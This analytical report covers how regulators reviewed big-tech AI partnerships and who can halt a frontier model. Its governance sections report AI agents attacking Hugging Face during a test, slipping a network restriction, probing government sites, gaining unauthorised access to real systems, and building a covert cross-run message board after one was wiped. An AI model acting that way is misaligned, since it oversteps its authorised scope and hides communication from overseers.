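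In the invented example, Harbour owns 30 per cent of Finch, supplies 80 per cent of its compute and holds a licence to its model, while Finch's founders have 51 per cent of the votes. The table assumes that Finch is large enough to meet the size thresholds everywhere.

| Harbour's position | UK | EU | Germany | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent, with votes | Merger | Probably not a merger | Merger | Open to review; Harbour must report it first |
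| 30 per cent, without votes | Possibly a merger | Probably not a merger | Merger | Open to review; no advance report |
| No shares, same contracts | Possibly a merger | Very unlikely to be a merger | Probably not a merger | Open to review only if the licence counts as a purchase of assets |
| 51 per cent, with votes | Merger | Merger | Merger | Open to review; Harbour must report it first |

Harbour's 30 per cent would be enough for Britain to treat the partnership as a merger, because Harbour could block major changes, such as rewriting the constitution, which in a British company need 75 per cent of the votes cast. The EU would probably not treat it as a merger, because the founders could still set the budget and choose the managers without Harbour.

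The British merger test is the one that most readily covers influence gained by contract alone. Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* explains that a company can meet the test without owning any of its partner if it can influence the partner's main commercial decisions in some other way, for example because the partner depends on it economically. The CMA applied this test to four AI partnerships and one hire-and-license deal between May 2024 and March 2025.

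### Microsoft and Mistral

Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral, a French developer founded in April 2023, through bonds that would convert into less than 1 per cent of its shares. Mistral agreed to use Azure for some of its computing and to offer its main commercial models there. The CMA considered whether these contracts gave Microsoft material influence despite its small stake.

In May 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft had not gained material influence over Mistral through their partnership. Azure would supply a fairly small part of Mistral's compute, and other companies, including Amazon, also sold access to Mistral's models. Mistral did not need Microsoft's consent for its commercial decisions, and Microsoft had no board seat or special veto.

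The case was small, but CMA officials used it to explain when a compute or distribution contract could amount to material influence. The developer would have to depend on the cloud company so heavily that the cloud company could shape the developer's commercial policy. Exclusivity or limits on how the developer sells its own technology would suggest such influence.

### Microsoft and Inflection

The Inflection case raised a more basic question, because Inflection kept its shareholders, chatbot and technology after the deal. British merger law applies to "enterprises", which it defines as the activities of a business rather than as legal entities. The CMA therefore had to decide whether Microsoft had acquired part of Inflection's business or only what the Supreme Court, in a 2015 case about a ferry company, had called "bare assets". A company that buys equipment and recruits staff on the open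 market acquires bare assets, which merger law does not cover.

Microsoft argued that Inflection's employees had individually chosen to resign, and that its offer to each of them did not depend on how many others accepted. Inflection could also continue to license its technology to anyone. The CMA answered that Microsoft had gained a team with established projects, shared knowledge and its own ways of working, which it could not have assembled by recruiting people separately. Inflection's waiver of legal claims was also a condition of the job offers, which ties the resignations to a single arrangement between the two companies.

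Inflection's UK sales were too small for the turnover test, so the CMA instead used shares of visits to chatbot websites in February 2024. It counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's product because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. On that basis, Microsoft and Inflection together had 60 to 70 per cent of visits, with Inflection contributing at most 5 percentage points.

The CMA cleared the merger in September 2024. Pi was not gaining users, and competitors told the CMA that they did not see its emotional intelligence as a serious threat. They could copy such features if customers came to value them.

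### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 through notes that could convert into non-voting shares. It could consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* states that Anthropic also had to tell Amazon about any possible change of control so that Amazon could make a counter-offer. The full text of the decision leaves out this requirement.

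The CMA considered whether the partnership gave Amazon material influence over Anthropic but did not reach a conclusion. *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) explains that Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million and that no reasonable category of product gave the companies a 25 per cent share. The CMA decided the case on these figures, regardless of the size of Amazon's investment.

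Two months later, the CMA did reach a conclusion on influence in Google's case, finding in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Google's shares had no votes, it had no board seat, and other investors had the same or similar rights to consult Anthropic's managers. The agreements to supply compute and to sell Anthropic's models were not exclusive, and the CMA found no other source of influence in the companies' internal documents.

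Google's consultation rights were in a private side letter that the companies first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of it only in April 2024, while investigating Amazon. Authorities can demand such documents once they open a case, but nobody had to send this one to the CMA beforehand.

The finding about Google applied to the partnership as it stood in November 2024. Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) describes a far larger commitment, made 17 months later. Anthropic's sales have also grown enough to meet the turnover test that ended the Amazon case. At its second-quarter 2026 pace, Anthropic sells about $46 billion a year, so it would exceed the £100 million threshold if only about 0.3 per cent of its sales were in the UK. The CMA would still have to show that one of the new deals gave Google or Amazon material influence.

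### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI on 8 December 2023, three weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. It gave its decision on 5 March 2025. Microsoft accepted during the investigation that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, and the CMA agreed.

This admission did not help the CMA, because its time for reviewing the 2019 investment had run out. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), it saw no reason to investigate in 2019, when OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. Microsoft briefed it in February 2023 on the new $10 billion investment, and the CMA decided that Microsoft's level of influence had not changed. By December 2023, the CMA could act only if Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control.

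The CMA examined three ways in which Microsoft might have gained that control:

- **Investment and governance.** Microsoft had a right to appoint a director of the non-profit under its 2019 and 2021 contracts, but it never used this right and lost it in 2023. In the crisis of November 2023 the CMA thought Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver". It had less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal and very little direct contact with the directors afterwards. Without its support, however, Altman might not have returned.
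- **Compute.** Microsoft's control of OpenAI's computing gave it a high degree of influence. It had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds.
- **Technology rights.** In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But OpenAI did make a deal with Apple, to which Microsoft apparently had no objection.

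OpenAI changed its account during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's power over five critical inputs, and it later gave examples of how Microsoft had used that power. The published decision omits most of the details. When OpenAI changed its account, it was preparing the reorganisation and needed Microsoft's agreement, so it had a reason to stress how much pressure Microsoft could apply.

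The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. OpenAI had raised money from other investors, obtained a $4.4 billion line of credit from banks and made commercial deals that did not suit Microsoft. The CMA gave particular weight to the fact that Microsoft's exclusivity as OpenAI's compute supplier had been loosened in January 2025, six weeks before the decision. The law firm Macfarlanes suggested that the companies may have changed some terms because of the investigation. If so, the inquiry reduced Microsoft's influence over OpenAI even though it ended without a formal remedy.

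Some critics blamed politics for the CMA's decision. The government had been pressing regulators to support economic growth, and in January 2025 it replaced the CMA's chair with a former head of Amazon's UK business. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove as saying that technology companies had persuaded the prime minister "to defang our competition regulator". But the CMA had already declined to investigate in February 2023, under a different government, and OpenAI's agreements with other suppliers are evidence that Microsoft did not dictate OpenAI's policy. Outsiders cannot check the rest of the evidence because of omissions in the published decision.

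### Why the team counted and the investment did not

In Britain, the CMA can treat a deal as a merger only if it finds a recent event that raised one company's level of control over another's business. The price does not decide the question, so the same test applies to the roughly $650 million Microsoft paid in the Inflection deal and the $13 billion or so it invested in OpenAI.

The Inflection deal counted as a merger. Microsoft gained nearly all the people who ran the business, and their knowledge, in one transaction, and the CMA examined it within the time limit. At OpenAI, Microsoft built up its position over several years, and the legally important step was its first and smallest investment, of $1 billion in 2019. Later contracts could add to Microsoft's influence without creating a new merger, as long as OpenAI still made its own decisions.

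Harbour could exploit the same rule. Suppose it bought 30 per cent of Finch and supplied 20 per cent of Finch's compute while Finch was tiny, and the CMA did not object. Harbour could then raise its share of the compute to 80 per cent over five years. Each new contract would make Finch more dependent on Harbour, but the CMA could not step in until Harbour could decide Finch's policy.

### The European Commission and the German authority

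The European Commission began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in January 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that regulators saw no need for a formal investigation because the partnership fell short of a takeover. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, confirmed that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. She added that the Commission, acting under other competition rules, had sent Microsoft questions about the partnership's exclusivity clauses.

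The Commission regarded the Inflection deal as a merger, but Inflection was too small to meet the EU's turnover thresholds. Seven member states asked the Commission to review it anyway, under a procedure for referring national cases. On 3 September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina, that a country cannot refer a merger it has no power to review itself. The seven withdrew their requests, and the Commission announced on 18 September that it would take no decision.

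Germany's authority, the Bundeskartellamt, then decided that hiring Inflection's staff and licensing its technology amounted to a de facto takeover and came within German merger law, but it could not review the deal because Inflection did not have substantial operations in Germany. Three authorities agreed that the arrangement was a merger, but only the CMA could assess its effects.

The German case on OpenAI ended for a similar reason. According to a post on the legal site LexBlog, the Bundeskartellamt found that Microsoft had enough influence over OpenAI to satisfy the German test. But OpenAI had no substantial activity in Germany before 2023, and the authority did not think the 2023 investment had strengthened the existing relationship. In both Britain and Germany, Microsoft had gained its influence when OpenAI had little or no local business, and because it already had that influence,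 the much larger later investment did not count as a new merger.

Several EU countries can call in deals for review that fall below their usual thresholds, and the Illumina ruling left those powers intact. In 2024 Italy used its power to call in Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides AI chips among users. Italy referred the purchase to the Commission, which approved it that December.

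### The US staff report

In a January 2025 report, FTC staff found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had received shares and revenue-share rights through their partnerships with AI developers, along with varying rights to be consulted, to exercise some control and to limit the developers' dealings with others. Staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

The report raised three concerns. The partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get chips and skilled engineers. They could increase the engineering work and contract penalties involved in moving to another cloud. They could also give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their competitors lack.

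All five commissioners voted to release the report. Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, supported publishing its description of the partnerships but dissented from its discussion of possible harm, which he thought speculative. He became chairman three days after the report appeared. The evidence on contract terms is strong because it comes from the companies' own documents. The report has much less evidence of effects, such as developers who could not obtain compute or customers who paid higher prices.

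### Guidelines, investigations and lawsuits since 2025

The 2023 US merger guidelines name three ways a minority stake can harm competition: the investor may influence the target, compete less hard against it, or learn its secrets. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson kept the guidelines in force in February 2025. Google's stake in Anthropic fits the second concern, since Google earns something even when a customer chooses Claude over Gemini. But Google owns only around a seventh of the shares, so it would still gain far more from winning the customer itself.

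The European Commission started rewriting its merger guidelines in May 2025. The guidelines cover how it judges a merger's effects, so a new version would not change the definition of decisive influence, which is set in legislation. The British government is moving towards a narrower test. In January 2026 it consulted on making the material influence and 25 per cent share-of-supply tests more predictable for companies. However, the CMA was able to review the Inflection deal because those two tests are flexible.

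US authorities have questioned several hire-and-license deals. According to press reports, the FTC looked at Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept, and the Justice Department looked at Google's with Character.AI. Ferguson told Bloomberg in January 2026 that the FTC was examining whether companies used such deals to avoid merger review. Under US reporting rules, the authorities can disregard a structure that a company adopted to avoid filing and judge the deal by its substance. Penalties exceed $50,000 for each day of delay. The authorities would have to prove that the company chose the structure to avoid filing, and a buyer can answer that it wanted the people quickly and had no use for the rest of the company.

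The FTC has also been investigating Microsoft's cloud, software licensing and AI businesses since 2024, and in early 2026 it was reportedly collecting information from Microsoft's competitors. Whether or not Microsoft merged with OpenAI, the FTC can challenge conduct such as licence terms that make Office more expensive to run on a competitor's cloud.

In October 2025 a group of ChatGPT subscribers challenged the contracts directly by suing Microsoft in a federal court in California. They claimed that Microsoft's exclusive supply deal had kept OpenAI short of computing power, which raised the price of ChatGPT and lowered its quality. They do not need to show that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, but they must show that ChatGPT would have been better or cheaper if OpenAI had had more suppliers. This will be hard to prove because chips were scarce everywhere in 2023 and 2024. The exclusivity ended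 nine months before they sued, so the claim is mainly limited to damages for past harm.

Musk's companies have also brought competition claims. His case against OpenAI and Microsoft alleged, among other things, that OpenAI had discouraged its investors from funding competitors, and the judge refused an injunction on that point in March 2025. The 2026 trial concerned the charity claims instead. In August 2025 xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas, alleging that Apple's choice of ChatGPT for the iPhone shut out other chatbots.

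### Does merger law miss control by contract?

Critics of the present rules argue that merger law focuses on the wrong source of power. It developed for companies that gain control by buying voting shares, whereas a frontier developer may depend most on the company that supplies its compute and sells its models. The CMA's findings support this argument. It found that Microsoft could put significant pressure on OpenAI through computing power, but the CMA still had no jurisdiction. Companies can also build up such influence through many small contract changes, none large enough to count as a merger.

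The authorities reply that a partnership outside merger law is still subject to the rest of competition law. The Bundeskartellamt said that because Microsoft and OpenAI are not affiliated companies, their cooperation must comply with the ordinary rules. Those rules ban agreements between independent companies that restrict competition, but they generally treat a parent and its subsidiary as one company, so the ban does not cover agreements between them. If Microsoft had bought OpenAI, the two could have agreed, without breaking that ban, never to use another cloud.

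The CMA likewise said that its decision on OpenAI did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. Authorities have also gained stronger powers over the largest technology companies. In September 2024 the Bundeskartellamt decided that Microsoft was important enough across markets to fall under special German rules. In July 2025 a CMA inquiry into cloud services recommended considering similar measures for Microsoft and Amazon, and in November the European Commission opened investigations into whether their clouds should come under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the conduct of dominant online platforms.

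These rules work best against a particular term, such as a promise to use only one cloud. They are less suited to influence that comes from several lawful ties at once. Amazon, for example, both invests in and supplies OpenAI and Anthropic. An authority would have to prove a harmful agreement or the abuse of a dominant position, often years after the contract began, while merger review can stop a deal before it takes effect. Microsoft and OpenAI ended their exclusive cloud arrangement after more than five years, before any authority had ruled on whether it was legal.

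## Who can hold back a model under each arrangement

Competition authorities can rule on whether one company may buy or influence another, but developers themselves decide whether a particular model is safe to train or sell. Executives usually make the first decision, and a review body may advise them, overrule them or choose the directors who can dismiss them.

The table covers the main bodies at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, including one that OpenAI shares with Microsoft.

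| Body | Members | Formal power | Publicly known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | Staff; in 2025 the co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, chief operating officer, and Helen King, head of responsibility | Reviews research, projects and partnerships | No known case of stopping a frontier model |
| Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council | Staff, led by co-founder Shane Legg | Recommends safety measures for very powerful systems | No known case of stopping a frontier model |
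| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees who own no Anthropic shares | Elects and removes a majority of the board | Has appointed directors |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter (chair); in 2024 also Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman; Paul Christiano joined later | Can halt a release | No known case of overruling executives |
| Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board | Not named in Microsoft's 2023 description | Reviews powerful models before release | Reviewed GPT-4, but Microsoft ran a test without its approval |

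### Google's councils and Anthropic's trust

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets rules for models that could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon. Under the February 2025 version, Google may make such a model generally available only after an internal governance body accepts a safety case, a written argument that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The framework lists both of DeepMind's councils among the bodies that review these risks.

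A council could therefore hold back a model, but Google's managers choose the members and can rewrite the framework, and Pichai outranks everyone on both councils. Moving the responsibility team to global affairs also changed who supervises some of the reviewers. Outsiders learn little about any of this before a release. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and did not publish a safety report on it until weeks later.

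Anthropic's trust is more independent. The company set it up in 2023 with five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Paul Christiano, one of the first five, left in 2024 and later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The trust chose Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, as a director in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

Anthropic's trustees cannot cancel a training run or withhold a model themselves. They would have to replace enough directors to form a new majority, and the new board would then have to instruct or dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in a day in 2023 but could not make the decision last. Anthropic's trustees would also risk losing staff, and the founders and employees may be able to overrule them.

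Anthropic's executives make the day-to-day decisions. Under the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decided whether to go ahead with a risky model, and had to inform the board and the trust before going ahead. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

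After OpenAI disclosed an attack by its own agents in July, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of its tests. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations that summer and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The trust had no publicly known part in that decision.

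### OpenAI's committee and the pauses of 2026

In December 2023, a month after Altman's return, OpenAI published a plan that left safety decisions to executives but allowed the board to reverse them (The Star, *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*, 2023). The Safety and Security Committee later took on much of this work. Peters reported for The Verge in September 2024 that the company's leaders would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until OpenAI had addressed the concerns.

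The committee therefore relies on the executives it supervises for much of its information. Investors have even less influence. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat in July 2024, OpenAI promised its partners and investors regular meetings on its progress and on safety and security (Fortune, 2024). Microsoft could ask questions at these meetings but had no vote on whether to release a model.

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for the latest models it was preparing to release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. The pause followed the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

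On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use. The Associated Press linked the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

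These pauses are better evidence than a written policy, because they delayed products that OpenAI wanted to sell. They show that somebody inside the company could stop training and withhold a model. But the press reports attribute the decisions to OpenAI as a whole, so it is unclear whether Kolter's committee ordered them, approved them or only heard about them. The real test of the committee's authority would come if it refused to approve a model that executives wanted to release.

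OpenAI also decided when each pause would end. It restarted its largest run 23 days before the September incident, which suggests its new safeguards were incomplete. The people with authority to stop work may have lacked information earlier in the year. Rosenbacke and colleagues, drawing on a report by a UN scientific panel, note that engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

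### The joint board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up their Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review new models together. A paper that Microsoft prepared for Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 explains the procedure:

1. The companies agree on levels of capability that trigger a review.
2. Staff write up the model's risks, including the results of tests in which people try to make it misbehave.
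3. The board reviews the model before its first release or its use in another product.
4. Microsoft separately reviews any product that it builds on the model.

The description does not explain how the board makes decisions or what happens if the two companies disagree.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without the board's approval. Madhyamam Online, an Indian news site, reported that OpenAI had advised against the test. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4 and later confirmed it. According to a New Yorker investigation quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI director, heard about the test when an employee took her aside as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it.

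Altman's account of another review was also unreliable. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that he told directors the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, but that Helen Toner, another director, later learned it had approved only one. These accounts rely heavily on insiders, some of whom had fallen out with Altman, but Microsoft's confirmation supports the central claim about India.

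The joint board could withhold its approval, but it could not stop Microsoft, which already had the model and the servers to run it. No penalty became public. Microsoft announced its largest investment in OpenAI in January 2023 and put GPT-4 into Bing's public chatbot on 7 February, five weeks before OpenAI released the model under its own name.

### What Microsoft could do with a model OpenAI shelved

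*OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a forum post from before the 2025 contract, raises the concern that Microsoft could make OpenAI's caution irrelevant, because if OpenAI had to share every model, Microsoft could release one that OpenAI thought unsafe. The post gives a reason to doubt that Microsoft had such complete access: Bing's chatbot lacked training from human feedback that OpenAI had already given GPT-4. But the missing training also means that Microsoft released a less refined version of the model to the public.

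OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra raised the practical question of whether its contract with Microsoft would have allowed Microsoft to sell the model anyway, though nothing public suggests that Microsoft wanted to.

Under the October 2025 terms between Microsoft and OpenAI, "models intended for internal deployment or research only" count as research IP, and Microsoft's licence to research IP ends by 2030. Research IP does not include model weights, to which Microsoft keeps its rights. OpenAI intended to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public but later decided against it. Microsoft's licence to models through 2032 covers Astra if the original intention determines its status. If the later decision does, Astra has become research IP, although its weights may not have.

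That distinction mattered little while Microsoft had rights to both categories, but it became important after the April 2026 amendment. In *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*, a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times, OpenAI described a process to stop transferring frontier research IP "other than what is necessary for Microsoft to commercialise". OpenAI could argue that Microsoft needs nothing from a model that is not for sale. Microsoft could answer that its licence lets it sell models itself, whatever OpenAI decides. Microsoft's April announcement refers only to "OpenAI IP for models and products", which does not settle the question.

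The phrase "appropriate safety guardrails" gives OpenAI limited help in withholding a model from Microsoft. The October terms use it alongside Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI, which OpenAI had not declared, and the April summary omits it. Even where the phrase applies, the published wording does not specify who decides which guardrails are appropriate, or whether OpenAI may withhold a model until Microsoft adopts them.

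The companies have also not published when OpenAI must deliver a model's weights. If OpenAI must deliver them only on release, it can keep a model from Microsoft by shelving it. If it must deliver them when training ends, Microsoft may already have a copy by the time the model is shelved. If OpenAI trained the model on Azure, the weights would be on Microsoft's machines, but storing a customer's files does not in itself give a cloud company the right to use them.

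Microsoft's own safety rules would also apply, though how strictly is uncertain. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft tests its most advanced models during training, before deployment and at least every six months for signs of dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or evading human control. It promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot reduce enough.

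The framework covers any model subject to the main laws on frontier AI. It also covers another company's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If OpenAI trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, Microsoft would have to use more than 10²⁶ to meet this condition, far more than it would need to adapt the model for Copilot. If Microsoft did not know the original figure, its default threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or 30 times lower. Ordinary fine-tuning would probably not trigger the framework's tests, so they would apply only if Microsoft counted OpenAI's model as subject to the laws. Microsoft's 2023 policy of reviewing each product would still apply if it remains in force.

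### Does one partner's promise bind the other?

A contract normally binds only the companies that sign it. OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general therefore restrict OpenAI and its Foundation, and give neither official a right to stop Microsoft from using a model it already holds. A published safety policy is weaker still, because the company that wrote it can usually change it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with such policies, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. Each company writes its own policy, so companies that trade with each other can follow different rules for the same risk.

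One partner's contractual rights can also stop the other from keeping a promise. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made protecting this promise his main demand in the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. According to the New Yorker, he discovered as the deal was closing that Microsoft could block any OpenAI merger. Tech Brew described this as a veto over the promise.

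Amodei concluded that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". That may overstate it, since OpenAI could have stopped competing or shared safety research without a merger. But OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's consent to combine its staff, models and computers with a rival's. Altman told the New Yorker that he did not remember Amodei confronting him about the provision. The companies have not disclosed whether Microsoft's right to block a merger survived later versions of the contract.

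A developer can bind its partner by writing a safety condition into the licence, with a right to withhold new models if the partner breaks it. The October 2025 guardrails clause may have been an attempt to do this, and OpenAI's new agreement with Grok Build includes protections on how customers use its models. Such a condition works only if the contract defines a breach and the developer can detect one.

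### What a computing supplier can see and stop

A company that supplies compute might be able to stop a model even if the developer's own directors would not. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments give cloud companies this role. The companies would protect model weights from theft, keep records of large customers, check certain facts about those customers' work and restrict customers who broke the law.

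Suppliers already have some of the necessary information. They know from billing how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and they can collect basic technical data on how the chips are running. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to distinguish a large training run from a service answering users, and to estimate its size.

For example, suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of their maximum speed, the run uses:

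50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million × 0.4 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ calculations

That would have exceeded the 10²⁶-operation threshold above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs. The order also directed officials to require cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained powerful models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Without access to the customer's code and files, the supplier cannot normally see what data the customer uses or whether it has tested the model for dangerous abilities. Heim and colleagues suggest that secure hardware could eventually let a customer prove such facts without revealing its secrets. Until then, a supplier might know that a very large training run is under way but not whether the resulting model is dangerous. A customer might also disguise a run or move it to a country with looser rules.

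A supplier could refuse new capacity, suspend a customer that broke its terms of use, or switch off the machines running a model already on sale. A case outside frontier AI suggests how this might work. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company had relied on its own business records, such as how much storage the unit used, and had not read the unit's content. The unit reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon.

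No cloud company is publicly known to have cut off a frontier developer over an unsafe model, and cloud companies would have strong reasons not to. If Amazon withheld computing from Anthropic without a contractual justification, it might commit a serious breach, which would let Anthropic cancel its $110 billion commitment. Anthropic also has several suppliers, which protects it from commercial pressure but would weaken a safety cut-off. Google owns both the chips and the laboratory, so refusing to supply computing would be another internal decision by Pichai.

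### Giving an outsider the power to stop

In September 2026 Amodei promised independent evaluators the same access to Anthropic that its employees have, and Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. This would help outsiders find problems before a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this access is not yet supervision, because the laboratories have not described any outsider who could stop a training run or a release.

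Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct on 14 September for six weeks of public comment. The draft says Microsoft's models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their own scope, adopt goals nobody gave them or hide their reasoning from human auditors. Rosenbacke and colleagues support the rule on shutdown but point out that it governs the model and does not identify who at Microsoft would order the shutdown.

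On 29 September, Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, in which the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft holds OpenAI's models and both sell computing to OpenAI and Anthropic. An auditor's report might embarrass a company into delaying a model, but the accord gives the auditor no legal power to order a delay.

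*Who Can Say No?* proposes a stronger arrangement, with three measures:

- **Named decision-makers.** A laboratory would record who made each important decision, who challenged it beforehand and whether anyone could still reverse it. Every AI agent would have a named owner and an expiry date.
- **An independent supervisor.** A team inside each laboratory could stop very large training runs, releases of highly capable models and the use of agents outside a closed test environment. A fund shared by the laboratories would pay the team, and no laboratory could dismiss its head.
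- **Two published times.** A laboratory would report how long it took to build each new system and how long an independent team needed to check it. It would also commit in advance to the checks it must finish before its next major step.

A laboratory could publish its records and times immediately, without waiting for its rivals. The supervisor's power to stop work would need a contract, and eventually a law. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that if a stop bound only the first laboratory to sign, that laboratory could lose its place at the frontier while its rivals continued. They therefore suggest that the stops take effect only after an agreed number of laboratories have signed.

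Rosenbacke and colleagues take banking as their model, where supervisors work inside banks but can order them to change. They acknowledge its failures. Switzerland's regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Bank supervisors can also usually rely on law, whereas a laboratory could withdraw from a contract or move its work abroad. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have a stake in the subject.

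Their proposal also assumes that the people in charge can physically stop the system. During OpenAI's tests in 2026, its agents used an internal service as a message board to communicate across runs that were supposed to be separate. OpenAI rebuilt the service and wiped the board. The agents built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

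## Do these arrangements concentrate control of frontier AI?

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether anyone can stop a dangerous model. Other critics of the industry worry that a handful of companies can build the most capable models while everyone else depends on them. Their argument runs through five claims:

1. Training a frontier model takes inputs, above all compute, that few companies own.
2. Those companies obtain rights over AI developers in exchange for the inputs.
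3. The rights amount to control.
4. A few companies therefore control what the most capable AI can do and who can use it.
5. This concentration of power is dangerous.

Few people defend all five, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Who owns the compute

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that frontier training would soon be out of reach for almost every company. He thought that by 2030 a single training run could use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, in a data centre that needed five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how an early advantage grows, as compute produces better models, better models attract customers, and the customers' payments buy more compute.

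Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, five US companies owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Google alone owned the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips.

| Owner | Approximate share of world AI compute, end of 2025 |
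|---|---|
| Google | 25 per cent |
| Meta | 10 per cent |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together | 35 per cent |
| Chinese companies together | Just over 5 per cent |
| Everyone else, including xAI and smaller cloud companies | 25 per cent |

The figure for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle is the five companies' total minus the figures for Google and Meta. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that provides them, so nearly all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use are listed under their cloud providers. The estimates leave out chips smuggled into China.

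These figures support the claim that few companies own the compute. But no company owns much more than a quarter of it, and all five except Meta rent compute to others and compete for customers. Belfield also thought that no start-up could raise the money for frontier training, yet Anthropic had raised $141 billion two years later. He was closer to the truth in expecting that only technology giants and the developers in "compute partnerships" with them would be at the frontier.

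The balance of power between cloud companies and AI developers could shift. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 per cent of the world's compute and expand a third faster each year than the world total, which includes their own. They would use about 80 per cent within five years. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but in that case the cloud companies would own the machines and depend mostly on two customers.

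### Do the rights amount to control?

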